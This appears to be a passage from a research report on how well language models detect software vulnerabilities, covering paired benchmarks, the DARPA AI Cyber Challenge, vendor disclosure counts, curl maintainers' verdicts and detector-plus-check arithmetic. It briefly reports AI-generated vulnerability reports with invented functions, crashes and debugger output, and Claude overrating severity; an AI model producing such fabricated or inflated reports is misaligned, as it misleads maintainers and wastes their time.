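Control flow distinguishes the early check from the late check, and data dependence distinguishes the early check from the check on the wrong variable. Neither is enough to tell whether the code is safe when the caller does the check, because the limit is then in another function. In that case, the analyser has to follow `len` from `handle` into `store_name`.

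A simple rule can produce all five verdicts from these facts. If a language model gets the verdicts right with this table in its prompt, its success is mostly due to the analyser. The model could still contribute by choosing which facts to request or by explaining the result. It might also help with flaws that are harder to express as a rule, such as a missing permission check.

Several systems combine language models with program analysis. According to *AEGIS* (2026), LLMxCPG uses one trained model to write queries over a graph of a program's syntax, control flow and data dependence, and a second model to classify the code that the queries return. *AEGIS* itself uses a graph to guide the model's reasoning, while *VulTriage* (2026) adds three kinds of context to the prompt. Both are evaluated on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs.

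*Representation Matters* (2026) compares ways of presenting a program to a language model, using 107 cases from PrimeVul. The cases cover five types of weakness, including integer overflow and the use of freed memory. One representation requires a compilable copy of the project, which makes it harder to use on old or incomplete code.

Correct facts about the code do not guarantee a correct verdict on whether it is vulnerable. Steenhoek and colleagues found this with their list of null checks, and Loose and colleagues found it with statements connected to a patch.

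A model can also rely too heavily on a static analyser, which makes mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies how language models respond to evidence from these analysers, starting with 187 PrimeVul pairs from 60 projects, and calls their deference to it asymmetric. If an analyser warns about `memcpy` in both the version with the unchecked copy and the version with the early check, a model that accepts every warning will flag both.

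Researchers could measure this by testing the same pairs with correct facts, with deliberately false facts and with none. For the late check, the false fact would be that the comparison runs before the copy, although the code in the prompt shows the opposite order. A model that reads the code should detect the contradiction. If a model calls the function safe anyway, its score with correct facts mainly measures the analyser's accuracy.

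## Evidence from finding vulnerabilities in real projects

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that its developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity. A later version, Opus 4.8, got only 17.7% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled pairs right. Both results can be true because a system searching a real project can test suspected vulnerabilities and discard the false ones.

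### A contest with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is unusual because the organisers knew how many flaws there were to find. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code without human help.

The organisers had planted 70 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so all seven missed the other 16. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The news site CyberScoop reported that 12 of these were in Java code and six in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones.

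Together the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models, about 26,000 for each of the 72 vulnerabilities, though some queries were for writing patches. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked about each function three times. The effort cost $359,000, or about $5,000 per vulnerability. The scoring rewarded accurate submissions, but these totals do not include false alarms.

### Counts from the AI companies

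Google's agent Big Sleep had found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In August 2025 Google announced that it had reported 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each one, and people reviewed the reports before Google sent them, according to AI News. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, has a separate tool that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. These led to 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more on the way, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. In one investigation, the tool found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days.

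OpenAI's Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits*. The Decoder reported that 14 of its open-source findings had CVEs at that point. According to OpenAI's announcement, the false-positive rate fell by more than 50% during the trial, but the announcement doesn't give the rate itself, so the fall could have been from 80% to just under 40% or from 10% to just under 5%.

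Anthropic publishes more detail. In its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists these totals for open-source software as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic engaged the six firms, which reproduce each issue and judge whether it is real. The 94.2% applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed, not to everything the models produced, and the programme gives priority to candidates rated critical or high. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The firms did not check 3,225 of the reports that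 went to maintainers.

Patches are stronger evidence because the maintainers had to agree that something needed fixing. But they arrive much later, so the 629 is a minimum.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts the confirmation rate. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's public ledger showed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. But withdrawn entries are not necessarily false alarms, since the label also covers duplicates of known issues and entries replaced after an edit, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

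Garrity's figures on severity are more informative. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Figures from May in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also show Claude rating severity higher than reviewers did. Of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers accepted 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

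### What the curl maintainers made of 45 reports

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, publish their own verdicts on reported vulnerabilities. In November 2026 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, each with a reproducer (an input or script that triggers the problem). Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and a lead developer, gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

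| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified at least a bug, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A confirmation rate therefore means little unless we know who confirmed the reports and what they accepted. The curl figure may also be lower than it would be for most projects, because companies and volunteers had already scanned the code many times and the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for the lowest severity level.

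The completely wrong report reversed safe and unsafe code, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In a paired test, this error would count as a reversed pair.

### From invented crashes to too many real bugs

A year earlier, curl's problem was false reports. Stenberg's slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash and debugger output were made up. According to the summary of another of his talks, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, other reports raised an alarm because the code used a common C function such as `strcpy`, much like the surface cues in the laboratory studies. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid, and on February 1, 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

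In March, the share of reports that curl's maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15% or 16%, about the level before AI-written reports became common, while the number of reports was about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg, who described the change in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also ran an informal poll in which people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, reported the same trend, though projects without the trend had less reason to answer. It is also hard to say how much of curl's improvement came from better models, because the project had just stopped offering money for reports, which removed one reason to send in guesses.

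By October, all of the hundreds of recent reports to curl had involved AI in some way. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg called them typically accurate and said they often included good reproducers. Their remaining weakness was in judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how serious it was, which Stenberg says human reporters also do badly.

Accurate reports still take time to check. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026, curl received more than one report a day in May and about ten a day in late October. That month the project began handling all reports of low or medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes the change to overload. Real but minor flaws had replaced invented ones as the main burden, and the maintainers had more of them than they could comfortably handle.

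### How a check rescues a noisy detector

A system that searches a whole project can read callers and type definitions, choose which files to examine, and analyze the same file several times. It can also run the program. OpenAI says that Aardvark, the forerunner of Codex Security, tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it. A model in an independent paired test can normally do none of this.

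Suppose a model flags both the unchecked copy and the early check from the first section. A system that can run code tests both versions with `n` set to 500, using a tool that detects memory errors. Only the unchecked copy overflows its buffer, so the system keeps that flag and drops the other. The same test also catches the versions that check too late or check the wrong variable, even though they look safe.

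Running the code can also give a misleading result. In the checked-caller example, a small test program that calls `store_name` directly would overflow the buffer, although the real program is safe. The test has to send its input through the same entry point an attacker would use.

In a project with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, a detector that flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 80% of the safe ones would raise 18 correct flags and 7,984 false ones, so only about one flag in 445 would be right. These rates are similar to GPT-5.2's on the pooled pairs, where it flagged 93% of vulnerable functions and 84% of patched ones, though it might well flag a smaller share of ordinary functions than of patched ones.

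Now add a check that confirms two thirds of the real flaws and wrongly passes one false alarm in 2,000. It leaves 12 real flaws and about 4 false alarms. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}=\frac{20}{9{,}980}\times\frac{0.9}{0.8}\times\frac{2/3}{1/2{,}000}\approx 3$$

The detector multiplies the odds by 1.125, and the check multiplies them by about 1,333. In the table, the same check follows each of four detectors.

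| Detector | Flags to check | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of flaws, 80% of safe code | 8,002 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Flags 80% of all functions at random | 8,000 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 73% |
| Flags every function | 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 73% |
| Flags 90% of flaws, 5% of safe code | 517 | 12.0 | 0.2 | 98% |

Even for a detector that ignores the code, 73% of surviving reports are correct, so a high confirmation rate is weak evidence that the model's initial reports were accurate. A better detector mainly saves work. The one in the last row finds as many flaws as the one in the first row with about a fifteenth of the checks, which matters when each check requires building a program and searching for an input that triggers the flaw.

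### One flaw tested both ways

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, seems to be the only group to have published results for the same flaw in both settings. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system's network file system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort first gave six models the vulnerable function alone, with a note that the length came from the network, and later gave them the patched version. Each model judged each version three times.

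Fort's *System Over Model* then describes a simple pipeline. One query summarizes a file, a second looks for flaws, and further queries, which can search the rest of the code, try to refute each finding. The pipeline never runs the program. Fort again used six models, but only three of them (GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B) were in both tests.

| Test | Vulnerable version flagged | Patched version flagged | Difference |
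|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone, six models | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 33 points |
| Pipeline, six models | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 67 points |
| Function alone, the three shared models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 56 points |
| Pipeline, the three shared models | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 56 points |

The comparison across all six models, in which the pipeline looks twice as good, mixes the effect of the pipeline with a change of models. For the three shared models, the pipeline removed three false alarms and lost three correct detections, so the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Nine runs on each version of a single flaw are weak evidence either way. The pipeline had the harder task of finding the flaw in a 1,653-line file, but its score on the patched file counted only reports of this flaw, which makes a false alarm less likely.

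Some of the false alarms on the patched function came from missing context. Models flagged the risk that a negative length could pass the new check, but a header file declares the length as unsigned, so it can't be negative. The pipeline's reviewing step could look up that declaration.

Fort then ran the pipeline on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived, and Fort's team closely reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of those when Fort wrote. Fort does not give a confirmation rate for the reviewed findings, and nobody checked the rest by hand.

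An outside rerun was less flattering. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the pipeline on about 50 files with two small open models, and both seemed to miss the known flaw. A second run found it. If a model has a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw and its attempts are independent, five attempts find it with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^5\approx 87\%$$

Every attempt also adds false alarms, though, and in this rerun they hid the real finding until clearbluejar changed the system. Repeated attempts help only if the filter can remove the false alarms they add.

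### What the counts leave out

Outside contests with planted flaws, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system missed, but curl's record suggests that the number can be large. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's restricted model Mythos could not find any more flaws in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Within days, AISLE found six vulnerabilities with CVEs (Fort, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). The curl release of October 14 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one that was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

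The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on effort, so it is a poor way to rank models. In May, Mythos had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, which left fewer easy flaws to find. Stenberg's post then drew more people to the code, and the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time, according to AISLE. Its engineers have found 35 in total, which Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), but they spent about a year on it. Nobody knows how many other people scanned the same code and found nothing.

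A confirmed flaw also doesn't show why the model first flagged the code. A model can flag code only because it contains `memcpy`, and the code can still turn out to have a real overflow. To tell whether the model relied on such cues or on reasoning, researchers would need its first verdicts on both the vulnerable code and its patch, including those that the check later rejected.
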